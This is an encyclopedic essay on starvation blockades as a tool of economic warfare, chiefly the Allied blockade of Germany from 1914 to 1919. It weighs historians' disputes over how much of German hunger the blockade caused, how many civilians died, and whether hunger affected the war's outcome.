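# Starvation blockades against populations that sustain an enemy's war economy

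## How cutting off food is meant to weaken a war economy

A starvation blockade is an attempt to weaken an enemy country by keeping food or fertiliser from its people. The best-known cases are from the twentieth century. Britain and its allies blockaded Germany from 1914 to 1919, and German submarines attacked the shipping that fed Britain in both world wars. In 1941 Nazi planners set out to seize the food of the occupied Soviet Union and let millions of its inhabitants starve. This was plunder rather than blockade, but the logic was similar. From 1990 to 2003 the United Nations restricted trade with Iraq. Historians and epidemiologists still disagree about how many people died in some of these cases and how far hunger changed the outcome.

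In the strict sense, a *blockade* is a belligerent's use of force, usually naval, to stop goods from entering or leaving enemy territory. A *siege* does the same to a single town or fortress, normally by surrounding it with troops. *Economic sanctions* are legal bans on trade or finance with a country, imposed by states or the UN Security Council. They range from comprehensive trade bans to targeted measures such as asset freezes and travel bans (Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2022). Comprehensive bans are the most likely to affect what a whole population eats.

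Scholars distinguish economic warfare from sanctions in different ways. In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work*, the economic historians Broadberry and Harrison (2025) define economic warfare as armed attack on an enemy's economy, and sanctions as peaceful measures that belong to peacetime. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, the political scientist Pape (1997) distinguishes them by purpose instead, with economic warfare meant to reduce the enemy's military capability and sanctions meant to cause enough economic pain that the government changes its policy. A food blockade can have both purposes at once, so it is unclear what it means to say that one "worked" unless the purpose is specified.

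The target is the *war economy*, meaning the labour, industry, farming and transport that a belligerent uses to keep fighting. It can include most of a country. Supplying a mass army in the twentieth century could take from one third to two thirds of national resources, according to *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* (2020). Miners, railwaymen, farmhands and the women who fill shells sustain the war economy directly, and the people who cook for them and look after their children sustain it indirectly. Infants and the bedridden depend on the same food supply but contribute nothing to the war effort.

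An attack on this economy reduces the force that the enemy can raise and equip later, but does little to the army already in the field. For this reason, Broadberry and Harrison tie economic warfare to wars of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other.

### The causal chain

The theory behind a food blockade has six steps:

1. Less food or fertiliser arrives.
2. The government divides what is left.
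3. People whom the government does not protect eat less.
4. Workers weaken, or protest.
5. Output falls, or political support does.
6. The government changes course.

Some observers before 1914 expected this sequence to run quickly. Jan Bloch, a Polish financier, thought in 1899 that an industrial country cut off from imported food would soon starve. Norman Angell, writing in 1910, expected the collapse to come from closed factories and mass unemployment instead. Broadberry and Harrison, drawing on case studies from three centuries, report that the quick collapse did not happen. Each time, something stopped or slowed the sequence, and this could happen at any step.

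### Stocks, substitutes and Olson's argument

Losing a cargo of grain can leave a country short of food within weeks, while losing a cargo of nitrates for fertiliser reduces the next harvest. In the meantime the government can run down stocks, economise, plough up marginal land, buy through neutral neighbours, smuggle, find a new ally or conquer farmland. Broadberry and Harrison found examples of all of these, and they think attackers typically underestimated how many options a blockaded country had.

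A government that expects a blockade can also begin *import substitution* in peacetime, replacing foreign goods with domestic goods or other materials. But the imports that are easy to replace disappear first, leaving those the country cannot make itself, so each ton the blockade then stops does more damage.

The general case for doubting blockades comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. A column on the economics site VoxEU summarises his work, which began with the example of bombing. Between August and October 1943, American aircraft largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that held about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity. Allied analysts considered ball bearings essential to munitions, but the raids had almost no observed effect on German war production. Many machines had used ball bearings where plain ones would do, and the Germans kept the remaining supply for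 the uses that needed it while they rebuilt capacity at dispersed sites.

In a 1963 book on British food supplies, Olson extended the point to food. He argued that a good is essential only for some of its uses. A country that loses a tenth of its wheat gives up the least valuable tenth of its wheat use. Before the Second World War, Britain got nearly two thirds of its calories from abroad, yet its calories per person held roughly steady through the submarine campaign.

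Olson accepted that blockades can work. Substitution works when the economy is rich enough that every commodity has plenty of dispensable uses, and when the interruption is partial. German oil was his example of substitution failing. Repeated bombing of the synthetic fuel plants in the summer of 1944 pushed supply permanently below consumption, and the loss of Romania's oilfields that August left Germany with only what it could produce at home. By December the army was planning an offensive that relied on fuel it hoped to capture.

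The limits on substitution are probably tighter for food than for ball bearings. An engineer can use a plain bearing instead, but the only substitute for calories is other calories. A country can grow more food, shift people from meat and butter to bread and potatoes, and feed people the grain that animals would have eaten. A poor country where most people already live on bread has little room to make these changes.

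In Broadberry and Harrison's account, substitution also becomes steadily more expensive. Stocks and easy savings hide the damage at first, but further economising then cuts into civilian consumption. An apparently healthy first year is therefore weak evidence that a blockade has failed.

### Who gets the food that is left

A country's total food supply does not determine who goes hungry. The economist Sen (1981), in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, pointed out that famines often happen without any significant fall in food per head. He looked instead at *food entitlement*, a person's ability to get food legally by growing it, trading for it, or claiming it from the state. When food prices double, a farmer with a full barn eats as before, and a clerk with a ration card may too, but a pensioner with only a fixed income does not.

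Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, argues that a food shortage did not cause the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. The victims were mainly rural. Subsidised food kept Calcutta's residents fairly safe, and most of those who died in the city were destitute people from the countryside who had come looking for food.

In a blockaded country the government decides many of these entitlements through *ration priority*, the order in which it feeds soldiers, key workers and everyone else. Broadberry and Harrison call the result the displacement effect, in which the regime protects its own priorities whatever the attacker aims at and shifts the losses onto people outside them. Pape gives the example of white-ruled Rhodesia, where black incomes fell under sanctions while white living standards rose.

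Suppose a country imports 20 percent of its calories, grows the other 80 percent, and has no food stocks. Assume also that everyone ate the same amount before the war. A blockade then stops all the imports, and home output falls by 15 percent because the army has taken farmhands and there is less fertiliser. The country is left with 80 × 0.85 = 68 percent of its pre-war calorie supply.

If the government feeds a protected third of the people as before, that third takes 33.3 of the 68. The other two thirds share the remaining 34.7, so each person gets 34.7 ÷ 66.7, or about 52 percent, of their former food. In general, if *S* is the share of supply remaining and *p* is the share of people protected, everyone else gets (*S* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) of their former food.

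| Share of people protected | Food left for each unprotected person (invented example) |
|---|---|
| None | 68% of pre-war |
| One third | 52% |
| One half | 36% |

Fifty-two percent of a pre-war diet of 3,000 calories a day is 1,560 calories. Equal shares would have given everyone 2,040, which would have left people hungry but in far less danger.

The fall in home output also matters a great deal. If the country had lost only its imports, the unprotected would have had 70 percent of their former food. The blockade still accounts for most of the loss in the example, 20 of the 32 points. But in Germany during the First World War, Broadberry and Harrison put the loss of domestic supply at three to five times the loss of imports, and they blame Germany's own mobilisation for it.

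### From hunger to lost output

If the ranking works as intended, the miners and shell-fillers are in the protected third, and war production need not fall. The people on 52 percent are disproportionately the old, the sick and workers in trades the government can spare. The blockade then does most harm to the people who contribute least to the war. This is the theory's most serious weakness, and it is as much a moral problem as a practical one.

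This protection is imperfect, though, because a worker on full rations who has a hungry family will probably share them. If every protected person in the example split their food evenly with one unprotected person, both would be on about 76 percent, and the remaining third of the population would still be on 52. A government can also misjudge who matters and leave out the porters and stokers a munitions plant depends on.

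Hunger might work by provoking protest instead of by weakening people. According to the website Sanctions and Security, the conventional assumption about sanctions is that citizens in enough pain will press their rulers to change policy or remove them, but analysts have long considered this naive. Police and soldiers, who eat first, can put protests down. People may also blame the enemy. Pape argues that outside pressure is more likely to strengthen a ruler's nationalist credentials than to weaken them. Similarly, according to the VoxEU column, angry civilians facing economic warfare put up with substitutes they would have refused in peacetime.

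Broadberry and Harrison think there is always a point at which civilians have nothing left to give up and withdraw their cooperation. That point depends partly on physical exhaustion, and partly on civilians' willingness to keep working and their leaders' nerve to keep asking them to. Nobody knows beforehand where it lies. They borrow Hemingway's line about bankruptcy, "Gradually, then suddenly," to describe how a country approaches it.

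### Denial and punishment

Even when a country is hungry and its output is falling, its government still has to decide to stop fighting. Pape distinguishes two ways to bring about that decision. *Denial* removes the enemy's means to fight until its leaders see that they cannot achieve their goals. *Punishment* hurts its people until the leaders judge that those goals are not worth the suffering.

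To work by denial, a food blockade has to reduce military output or the army's own supplies, but rationing that puts soldiers and war workers first makes this difficult. A blockade used as punishment has to cause suffering that the rulers care about, so it fails if they are indifferent or already despise the people who are starving.

Pape's evidence favours denial over punishment. His 1996 book *Bombing to Win* examined 40 strategic air campaigns, and *Hammer and Anvil*, his later restatement of its argument, concludes that punishment is "rarely, if ever, effective". Those were bombing campaigns, so they apply to food only by analogy. War on the Rocks, an online journal of strategy, reports that critics have also found his categories too mechanistic. The criticism has some merit for food, because the same shortage can both weaken a worker and starve his children.

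Sanctions are a closer comparison, but researchers dispute how often they work. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 episodes between 1914 and 1990, or 34 percent. Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted five. He found that force had decided 18 of the others. Elliott objected that her study had tested whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it alone, and Pape defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). A more recent estimate, cited by the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, is about 30 percent. None of these figures isolates the effect of hunger. Severe economic damage alone does not seem to be enough, however. Pape noted in 1997 that Iraq had lost 48 percent of its national product for over five years without giving in.

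A wartime blockade is usually judged by what it adds to the fighting. Broadberry and Harrison find no case in which economic warfare alone could have won a protracted war. In *Economic Warfare*, Harrison (2023) describes economic warfare as slow but powerful in the end, and as a complement to military force.

### Counting the dead

Death certificates are a poor guide to how many people a blockade killed, because most victims of hunger die of something else, such as tuberculosis or pneumonia. Researchers therefore estimate *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what would be expected if earlier mortality rates or trends had continued. They can count the actual deaths if the records survive, but they always have to use judgement to set the expected number.

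Another invented country has 50 million people. Before the war, its death rate fell by 0.3 per thousand each year, reaching 15.0 in the last year of peace. In the fourth year of war, the rate was 20 per thousand, or a million deaths. How many of those deaths were excess?

- Measured against the last peacetime year, the excess is 5.0 per thousand, or 250,000 people.
- Against the average of the last five peacetime years, 15.6, it is 4.4 per thousand, or 220,000.
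- If the decline would have continued, the expected rate is 13.8 and the excess is 6.2 per thousand, or 310,000.

The highest figure is about 40 percent above the lowest, though the records are the same. The choice of baseline can also determine whether there are any excess deaths. According to the VoxEU column, death rates among children and adult civilians in Britain in 1942 were lower than in 1939, which suggests that lives were saved, but they were in line with the pre-war decline, which suggests no change from the trend.

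Conscription takes healthy young men out of the civilian population, which raises the civilian death rate even if nobody's health gets worse, unless the researcher adjusts for age. The total of excess deaths also includes deaths from bombing, epidemics, cold and the government's own mobilisation. To attribute part of that total to a blockade, a researcher must also estimate how many people would have died in the same war with the ports open.

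## How the Allied blockade of Germany worked, 1914–1919

The Allied blockade of Germany began in August 1914 as an attempt to keep war materials from the German army. By the spring of 1915 it covered all German trade, including food, and it lasted until July 1919, eight months after the fighting stopped. Britain's Royal Navy did most of the patrolling. Officials on land did much of the work, reading cargo lists and bargaining with neutral governments.

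### What Britain planned before the war

*Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer, 2020) traces the navy's planning to 1905, when a memorandum predicted that a blockade would do Germany considerable damage but would take time. In 1913 the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, gave up plans to station ships outside enemy ports because mines, torpedoes, submarines and coastal guns had made it too dangerous. It chose a *distant blockade* instead, which meant closing the exits from the North Sea.

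The naval historian Nicholas Lambert argued in his 2012 book *Planning Armageddon* that Britain had a plan to win quickly (Epstein, Brobst and colleagues, 2014, set out his case in *Roundtable Review*). British firms owned much of the world's merchant shipping, insured it, financed most trade through London and ran the telegraph cables. The plan was to deny Germany these services, which would wreck its financial system and force it out of the war. Lambert says that ministers adopted this plan in 1912 and authorised the Admiralty in advance to begin it when war came, but abandoned it within weeks of August 1914 because British shippers and bankers wanted to keep trading and American farmers could not get their cotton to Europe.

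Kramer rejects this, calling the evidence sparse and saying that Lambert can sustain the claim only by ignoring most of the documents. He also complains that the book leaves out the decisive years from 1916 to 1918 and the effects inside Germany, though that has little bearing on what ministers intended in 1912. The reviewers in the roundtable praised the book warmly, and *The Fourth Fighting Service* (2024), a paper on early British sanctions policy, still calls it essential on the pre-war period. But Lambert's argument relies on the premise that people generally expected a short war, and according to 1914-1918-Online's *Imagined War* (2025), recent research has overturned the belief that Europe's leaders expected one.

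The plan Lambert describes was aimed more at credit and shipping than at food, and it was barely tried. Harold James, one of the roundtable's reviewers, suggests that it would have hurt the United States more than Germany. The blockade Britain later built was slower and more conventional.

### From war materials to all trade

International law in 1914 let a belligerent seize *contraband*, meaning goods bound for its enemy that could help the enemy fight. Absolute contraband was made for war. Conditional contraband also had civilian uses, and a navy could seize it only if it was meant for enemy forces. Britain's first list, in August 1914, classed arms, explosives and warships as absolute contraband and food and fuel as conditional. A neutral ship could therefore still carry wheat to German civilians. That autumn the British government said explicitly that it did not intend to starve them.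 On 23 December Britain added more materials used in explosives to its list.

In February 1915 Germany declared the seas around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. Kramer stresses that Britain and France banned all goods of German origin or destination only after this. Britain put the ban into effect on 11 March 1915 with an order-in-council, a decree issued in the monarch's name. From then on, the ban covered food for civilians as well as food for soldiers.

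The Allies avoided calling this a blockade in public because it did not meet the legal definition. According to *A Forgotten Front* (2024), an article on the parallel blockade in the Mediterranean, international declarations of 1856 and 1909 required a blockading power to give notice and keep enough ships in place to prevent access to the enemy coast. The British patrols were far from the German coast. The British pointed out in a memorandum that a cordon outside German ports would have been useless anyway, because German trade would have moved through neutral ports.

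Kramer thinks the policy kept to the letter of international law but violated its spirit, which was to protect civilians. *A Forgotten Front* says the Allies broke the law by interfering with neutral shipping and by extending contraband to all trade.

In February 1916 the British government openly acknowledged its blockade by creating a Ministry of Blockade. This gave control to the Foreign Office, because the blockade now depended on negotiating with neutral states, although the Admiralty and much of the press wanted a more ruthless policy. The last stage began in April 1917, when the United States entered the war and started to cooperate. *A "Weapon of Starvation"* (Cundy, 2015) describes the development as a shift from a traditional naval strategy against military supplies to a "weapon of starvation", a phrase Winston Churchill used in 1919.

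### Patrol, inspection and intelligence

Germany's merchant ships disappeared from the oceans within a week of the war's start. Of about 1,500 ships, the Allies captured 245, 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. From then on, overseas goods for Germany had to travel in neutral ships.

Those ships could enter the North Sea through the English Channel or around the north of Scotland. The Dover patrol easily controlled the Channel, so any captain hoping to avoid inspection went north. There the Tenth Cruiser Squadron, which grew from eight ships to forty, patrolled the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland for three and a half years. Winter storms and submarine attacks damaged its old cruisers, and the navy replaced them with lightly armed merchant ships that could cope with the weather.

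The squadron sent the ships it intercepted to Kirkwall in Orkney, and later also to Lerwick or Stornoway. Customs officers there recorded the cargo and its origin, owner and intended recipient, and telegraphed the details to London. A contraband committee drawn from several departments then decided whether to release the ship, order it to unload part of its cargo, or send ship and cargo to a prize court, which ruled on whether captured property belonged to the enemy.

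The navy could not search every ship and let many continue without close inspection. It relied on trade intelligence to choose which to stop. Informants and consular staff in the United States and other neutral countries gathered copies of cargo lists and watched banks, insurers and merchants. An office in London, first called the trade clearing house and later the war trade intelligence department, used this information to write reports for the navy and the contraband committee.

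Boarding parties also tried to be polite. Sweden leaned towards Germany and the Dutch economy was closely tied to the German one, so a violent incident at sea might have brought either country into the war on Germany's side.

### The leak through neutral countries

The patrols could stop a ship bound for Hamburg, but a ship bound for neutral Copenhagen was harder to stop. Kramer compares New York's exports from August 1913 to September 1914 with the same period a year later. Exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. The Scandinavian gain of $84 million nearly equalled the German loss.

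This is strong evidence that American goods were reaching Germany through Scandinavia, but it does not show the quantity. Some of the increase may have replaced supplies that the Scandinavians could no longer get from the belligerents. Historians still dispute the scale of this trade, and Kramer notes an argument that the Admiralty exaggerated it.

British patrols did not control the narrow waters between Germany and Sweden and Norway, so the Allies could not easily stop goods from reaching Germany through these neutral countries. They had to limit what the neutrals imported. At a conference in Paris in June 1915, France proposed restricting neutral countries to their pre-war level of imports. The Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden then made agreements that let them import pre-war quantities of essential goods.

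These limits had a loophole, because Dutch farmers could sell their own produce to Germany while their neighbours ate imported food, without any imported cargo crossing the German border. In the first half of 1916, the Netherlands sent Germany food worth five million gold marks a day, which may have been as much as 28.5 percent of all German imports by value. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told a secret meeting of politicians that Germany would have lost the war early that year without such supplies.

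The Allies therefore had to control what the neutrals sold as well as what they bought. By the autumn of 1916 Britain had persuaded the Dutch to limit their exports to Germany. In March 1917 Lord Robert Cecil, the minister for the blockade, told Parliament that for some months no substantial quantity of goods had reached Germany from overseas, directly or through Scandinavia and the Netherlands. His statement did not cover goods the neutrals produced themselves, and Dutch food exports to Germany dried up only in 1918. By then the United States, which had protested British controls while it was neutral, had imposed an almost total trade embargo on the Netherlands.

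### Why German trade collapsed

By 1918 German imports had fallen to about one-fifth of their pre-war volume. Their value fell less, to about 39 percent, and Kramer thinks rising prices probably explain the difference.

| Year | German exports (billion gold marks) | German imports (billion gold marks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| 1915 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 1916 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 1917 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
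| 1918 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Germany's imports rose slightly in 1916, before the Allies closed the Dutch loophole. But its exports had collapsed by 1915, which left it with less foreign income to pay for imports, including goods that neutral merchants could get past the Allies. Its trade deficit from August 1914 to the end of 1918 came to 11.1 billion gold marks, which it had to cover with gold, foreign assets or credit.

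Kramer points out that 5.7 billion of Germany's 10 billion marks of pre-war exports had gone to countries that were its enemies by 1917, with Britain the largest buyer. He attributes roughly half the fall in exports to the loss of these markets, and the rest to the blockade and to Germany's own choices, since its factories were busy with war production and its government restricted many exports.

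The lost markets could explain three-quarters of the fall in exports, or 5.7 billion of about 7.5 billion marks, but this would blame the war for losses that the navy caused first. The United States was neutral until April 1917, yet German and Austrian exports there fell from $124 million in March to September 1914 to $22 million in the same months of 1915.

Kramer similarly argues that much of what Germans called the blockade was simply the Allies refusing to trade with their enemy. Before the war, Germany got almost half of its imported oilseeds from the British Empire, and in 1913 it got a fifth of its imported wheat from Russia. These countries stopped selling to Germany once they were at war with it.

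This correction is useful but slightly overstated. The United States had supplied about 40 percent of Germany's imported wheat in 1913, and its farmers were free to sell to Germany for most of the war. A refusal to sell would also have achieved much less without controls on neutral countries, because a Dutch or Danish merchant could have bought the same goods and resold them to Germany.

### Why the blockade outlasted the fighting

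Article XXVI of the armistice of 11 November 1918 kept the blockade in force. The Allies offered only to "contemplate the provisioning of Germany" and asked for its merchant fleet in return.

Kramer says the Allies' purpose was to make sure that Germany could not resume the war. Howard, in *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany*, thinks they also wanted to contain revolution. He cites a January 1919 memorandum in which the British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, argued that keeping the blockade would speed the signing of a peace treaty and let the Allies direct food to the areas resisting Bolshevism. In February, a fact-finding mission for the War Office advised against sending too much food too quickly, because the menace of starvation was "a powerful lever for negotiation". Kramer dismisses the German claim that the Allies were starving children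 out of vindictiveness. He may well be right, but the British documents show that officials knew about the hunger and considered it useful.

Disputes over ships and money prolonged the negotiations. German sailors' unions resisted the transfer of the merchant fleet, and France objected to Germany buying food with gold that could have gone to reparations. The two sides reached agreements at Trier in January 1919 and at Brussels in mid-March. Howard reports that under the Brussels terms, Germany gave up its ships and about £111 million in gold and foreign currency, and could buy 370,000 tons of food a month until September. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), the first Allied food reached Hamburg on 26 March, four and a half months after the armistice.

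Germany received much less food than it was entitled to buy. Howard counts 622,000 tons by the harvest, compared with the 2.2 million tons promised by the end of September. Kramer counts 346,029 tons by 28 June, but includes only grain, flour and fodder. Part of the problem was that Germany lacked money. Herbert Hoover, the American in charge of food relief, calculated that it needed 300 million dollars' worth of food over three months and had 40 million to spend.

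Germany also had food that was not reaching its cities. The army held about 1.5 million tons at the armistice, and farmers and large companies were hoarding more. American troops advancing to the Rhine reported well-fed people in the countryside, though there were shortages in the towns. Howard estimates that councils elected by German soldiers took about a million tons from military depots and big farms and distributed it. The Allies lifted the blockade on 12 July 1919, after Germany signed the peace treaty.

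### How many people died after the armistice

Howard calculates that 245,299 more civilians died in Germany between the armistice and the end of the blockade than would have died at the 1913 rate, and he blames the continued blockade. His calculation is more convincing than his claim about the cause.

By his own account, 40 percent of these deaths, or about 98,000, happened in November 1918. Even if the Allies had lifted the blockade at the armistice on the 11th, very little food could have crossed the ocean and reached German kitchens by the end of the month, so most of those people would probably have died anyway.

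Influenza also makes it harder to tell how many deaths the blockade caused. The pandemic's second and most lethal wave struck in the autumn of 1918, according to The National Interest's *Coronavirus Is A Killer*. Germany had averaged 78,820 civilian deaths a month in 1913. Howard's figures show 191,320 in October 1918 and 184,896 in November. Those two months account for about 80 percent of the excess for the whole year. Such a sudden jump looks more like an epidemic than like hunger, which builds up slowly.

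Estimates of how many Germans died of influenza differ widely. Berlin's medical society put the number at 209,000 in December 1918, and the American Medical Association lowered it to 150,000 in 1927. Howard relies on a German study from 1928 that implies only about 10,000, which is very hard to reconcile with the monthly figures. He argues more convincingly that hunger made infections deadlier, so some influenza victims would probably have survived with more food.

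His baseline may also make the total too low. German births fell by about half between 1913 and 1918, so there were far fewer infants at risk of dying, and the 1913 figures predict too many deaths for 1918 and 1919.

Excluding November, Howard's total is roughly 147,000 excess deaths between December 1918 and July 1919, when earlier food deliveries could have helped. Even this lower figure is hard to reconcile with his annual table, which lists only 71,449 for all of 1919. He does not estimate how many of these people would have lived if the Allies had let food in sooner.

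## Why Germany went hungry, who died and whether it decided the war

In December 1914 the Eltzbacher commission, a German panel of experts on food supply, reported that Germany imported 20 percent of its calories, 20 percent of its animal protein and 42 percent of its fats. The commission believed that Germans could close this gap by changing their diet and could fight on for many years. But from 1915 about two-thirds of German civilians were short of food. Historians still disagree about how far the Allied blockade caused the shortage, how many people died and whether hunger helped to end the war.

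### How much food came from abroad

Some historians put the import share higher than the commission's 20 percent. C. Paul Vincent and Belinda Davis both claimed that at least a third of Germany's food came from abroad, and Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, puts it at a quarter. Kramer sees no good reason to doubt the commission. Pre-war estimates ran from 10 to 20 percent, and the commission chose the top of that range, so it does not seem to have been trying to reassure the public.

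Germany's dependence on imports varied greatly by food. In 1913 it harvested 4.7 million tons of wheat and imported another 2.5 million. But it also grew more than 12 million tons of rye, its main bread grain, and exported more rye than it imported. For wheat and rye together, net imports were only about a tenth of the supply. Fats were a much bigger problem, because German farmers had replaced almost all their oilseed crops with sugar beet, and 97 percent of vegetable fats and oils came from abroad. Germany also imported about six million tons of animal fodder a year, so the import share depends partly on whether food from German animals raised on foreign fodder counts as domestic.

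### Why German farms produced less

The army took two-thirds of the men who worked on farms and many of the horses. Women, children, old men and prisoners of war could not make up for the loss. In Westphalia, the area under wheat fell by 32 percent during the war, potatoes by 31 percent and rye by 23 percent. Kramer assumes that the rest of the country was similar, but the national decline may have been smaller, because Westphalia's mines and steelworks competed with its farms for the remaining workers.

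Farmers were also short of fertiliser, which had been largely responsible for two decades of rising yields before the war. Germany had its own potassium and got phosphates from steelmaking, but all its saltpetre, a source of nitrogen, came from Chile. The explosives industry needed saltpetre too, so once the Allies cut off the supply, farms had to compete with munitions factories for nitrogen.

German chemists solved most of this problem. Shortly before the war, Fritz Haber had developed a way to make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure, using a catalyst. Carl Bosch, at the chemical company BASF, turned it into an industrial process. Factories can turn the ammonia into fertiliser, or into nitric acid for explosives. In July 1914 BASF was producing the equivalent of 6,000 tons of nitrogen a year. The state guaranteed it high profits, and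 it raised output to 200,000 tons. By the end of 1915, this process and another new one, which made calcium cyanamide, met 90 percent of the demand for nitrogen in explosives and 70 percent of the demand in farming.

This import substitution, which Kramer calls a success, clearly worked for munitions, but a 30 percent shortfall in nitrogen would still have reduced harvests. The farms had also lost most of their men, and the autumn of 1916 was wet, so *Starving Them Out* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018), an essay that treats the blockade as central to the war, goes too far in blaming that year's poor harvest mainly on the lack of imported fertiliser.

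Government policy made the shortage worse. 1914-1918-Online's *Food and Nutrition (Germany)* notes that officials had not planned for consumer shortages, and that landowners had exported much of their rye harvest to Russia just before the war. When the state set maximum food prices, farmers withheld their produce from the legal market and sold it privately.

The commission's plan for a new diet depended on those farmers. In 1911 Germans ate 52.3 kilograms of meat per person, almost as much as Americans, and farmers fed much of the country's grain and potato crop to animals. The nutritionist Max Rubner told the German parliament in December 1914 that a diet low in meat and fat could almost entirely make up for lost imports. He was probably right about the calories, but the diet required farmers to send their potatoes to the cities instead of feeding them to pigs, and many did not.

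### The turnip winter

The potato crop failed in autumn 1916. Landschaftsverband Rheinland, a regional authority, says rain rotted the potatoes, while Mental Floss' *Starvation Stalks Europe* blames a fungus called late blight. Both are probably right, since blight spreads in wet weather. City dwellers spent the winter eating swede turnips, which farmers normally fed to livestock, and Germans remember that winter as the "turnip winter".

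The cities were restless before the crop failed. In August 1916 Ruhr coal miners went on strike over food prices, a crowd in the industrial town of Hamborn threw rocks at officials, and hungry workers rioted in Hamburg for four days. According to Mental Floss, the authorities were especially alarmed that so many of the protesters were ordinary housewives.

How hungry people were that winter depended on where they lived and what they could pay. Berlin and the Ruhr suffered most. People in small towns and villages often had a vegetable plot, a pig or some rabbits. Farmers fed themselves first, and the rich bought on the black market. The army had priority over everyone, and Kramer says combat troops had no serious nutritional deficiencies.

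Arms workers also got larger rations, and sometimes meals at the factory, according to Cox. Their families did not get this extra food, so workers could keep their strength only by eating better than their children. Cox's measurements show that working-class children were the worst affected by 1918.

The historian Anna Roerkohl, whose research Kramer follows, blames farmers in the surplus regions for the catastrophe because they hoarded potatoes or fed them to animals while the cities starved. Some rural areas, especially in the eastern provinces, refused to deliver the food they owed. Hoarding explains why Berlin was hungrier than the countryside, but it would have done less damage if Germany had had food to spare.

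### How much of the shortage came from the blockade

Kramer considers the blockade a minor cause of the hunger. Germany had imported only a fifth of its calories, and it lost much of that by going to war with its own suppliers. Home production fell because the army took men and horses, and a coal shortage delayed the transport and processing of the food that remained. Distribution then failed, so people went hungry in Berlin while farmers in the east had food. He concludes that the blockade and other economic warfare caused at most half of the lost imports, and that domestic causes probably did more damage than all the foreign ones.

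He supports this with a comparison to Russia. Russia had exported large amounts of food before the war, yet its cities were critically short of food by 1916 because its railways were failing, the army had taken men and horses from the farms, and rationing did not work. This is good evidence that mobilisation alone can produce urban hunger, but lost imports may still have been important in Germany, which had much less surplus food to begin with.

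Kramer's argument about fats is weaker. He takes another historian's figure of 5,181 tons of fats imported through the blockade in 1917, calculates that this was 77 grams per person for the year, and concludes that the blockade made very little difference. But that figure counts only the fats that still arrived, and the damage came from losing the rest. By his own figures, Germany consumed 1.86 million tons of fats and oils a year before the war and produced 1.1 million, so imports supplied about 215 grams per person per week. The ordinary ration in 1917 was 100 grams a week. Some of the imported oil probably went into soap and paint, but the loss was still very large.

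The same figures support part of his case. Pre-war home production would have supplied about 315 grams of fat per person per week, three times the 1917 ration. Much of that home-produced fat had therefore disappeared too, or was going to soldiers, farmers and the black market. Neither the blockade alone nor domestic failure alone explains the shortage of fats.

A similar estimate is possible for calories. Losing all imports would have removed 20 percent of Germany's pre-war supply. A fall in home production of between a quarter and a third, roughly in line with the Westphalian acreage, would have removed another 20 to 27 percent. Lost imports would then account for between two-fifths and half of the missing food, and the blockade for at most about a quarter, using Kramer's ceiling. The blockade's share would be smaller if yields also fell on the remaining land, and larger if it included the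 effect of lost fertiliser and fodder on German farms.

These proportions differ from Broadberry and Harrison's claim that Germany lost three to five times as much domestic supply as imports. If the loss of imports removed 20 percent of the country's calories, a domestic loss three times as large would have removed another 60 percent, leaving a fifth of its pre-war food, too little to survive on. Their ratio is more plausible for bread grain, where net imports were only about a tenth of supply.

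Historians who see the blockade as central to Germany's hunger point out that it hurt farms as well as imports. *Starving Them Out*, which draws on Eric Osborne's 2004 history of the blockade, argues that cutting off fertiliser and fodder made domestic production less efficient and reduced the number and quality of livestock. Scientific American's *Starvation and Propaganda as Weapons of War, 1917* also puts most of the blame on the blockade, and quotes the historian Alexander Watson's judgement that Germany "teetered on the brink of starvation" in the second half of the war. However, Watson's phrase describes how severe the hunger was without identifying its cause.

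The two kinds of foreign loss are also hard to separate. Kramer counts Russian grain as a loss due to the war, but 1914-1918-Online's *Food and Nutrition* says Russian grain was among the goods that came to Germany by ship. Even a neutral Russia might have needed Allied permission to deliver some of it.

Bethmann Hollweg privately admitted that food from neutral neighbours had saved Germany from defeat in early 1916, which is the best evidence against calling the blockade minor. Those imports were a small part of what Germans ate, but losing a little food does far more harm when people are already close to the minimum than it would have done in 1913. The blockade probably caused less than half of the food shortage, but it still made the hunger much worse.

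### How many people died

Estimates of German civilian deaths range from 424,000 to 800,000.

| Deaths | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 424,000 | German study, 1928 | Civilian deaths traceable to the war, without influenza |
| 478,500 | Jay Winter, 1997 | Deaths from diseases related to hunger |
| 762,796 | Reich Health Office, December 1918 | Civilian deaths above the 1913 level, without influenza |
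| 800,000 | Vincent, 1985, and Roerkohl, 1991 | German estimates from just after the war |

The official death toll, usually rounded to 763,000, comes from a report dated 16 December 1918, when Germany was trying to get the Allies to lift the blockade. The report's title described the blockade as contrary to international law. Officials could hardly have had complete death records for 1918 by then, so they must have estimated part of the total. Vincent calls the method "peculiar" and thinks the result is probably too high.

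Influenza does not explain the difference between the official figure and the 1928 study's. 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses (Germany)* lists 150,000 influenza deaths in addition to the official 763,000, or about 913,000 in total. An encyclopedia article, *Blockade of Germany (1914–1919)*, reports that the 1928 study added about 200,000 influenza deaths to its 424,000, or about 624,000 in total. The totals are still almost 290,000 apart. Any influenza deaths that officials missed in 1918 would have been counted as blockade deaths.

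The official figure is probably too low in one respect, because its 1913 baseline, like Howard's, ignores the wartime fall in births. Prost (2014) warns in *War Losses* that civilian totals are much more conjectural than military ones and depend on how researchers define their terms.

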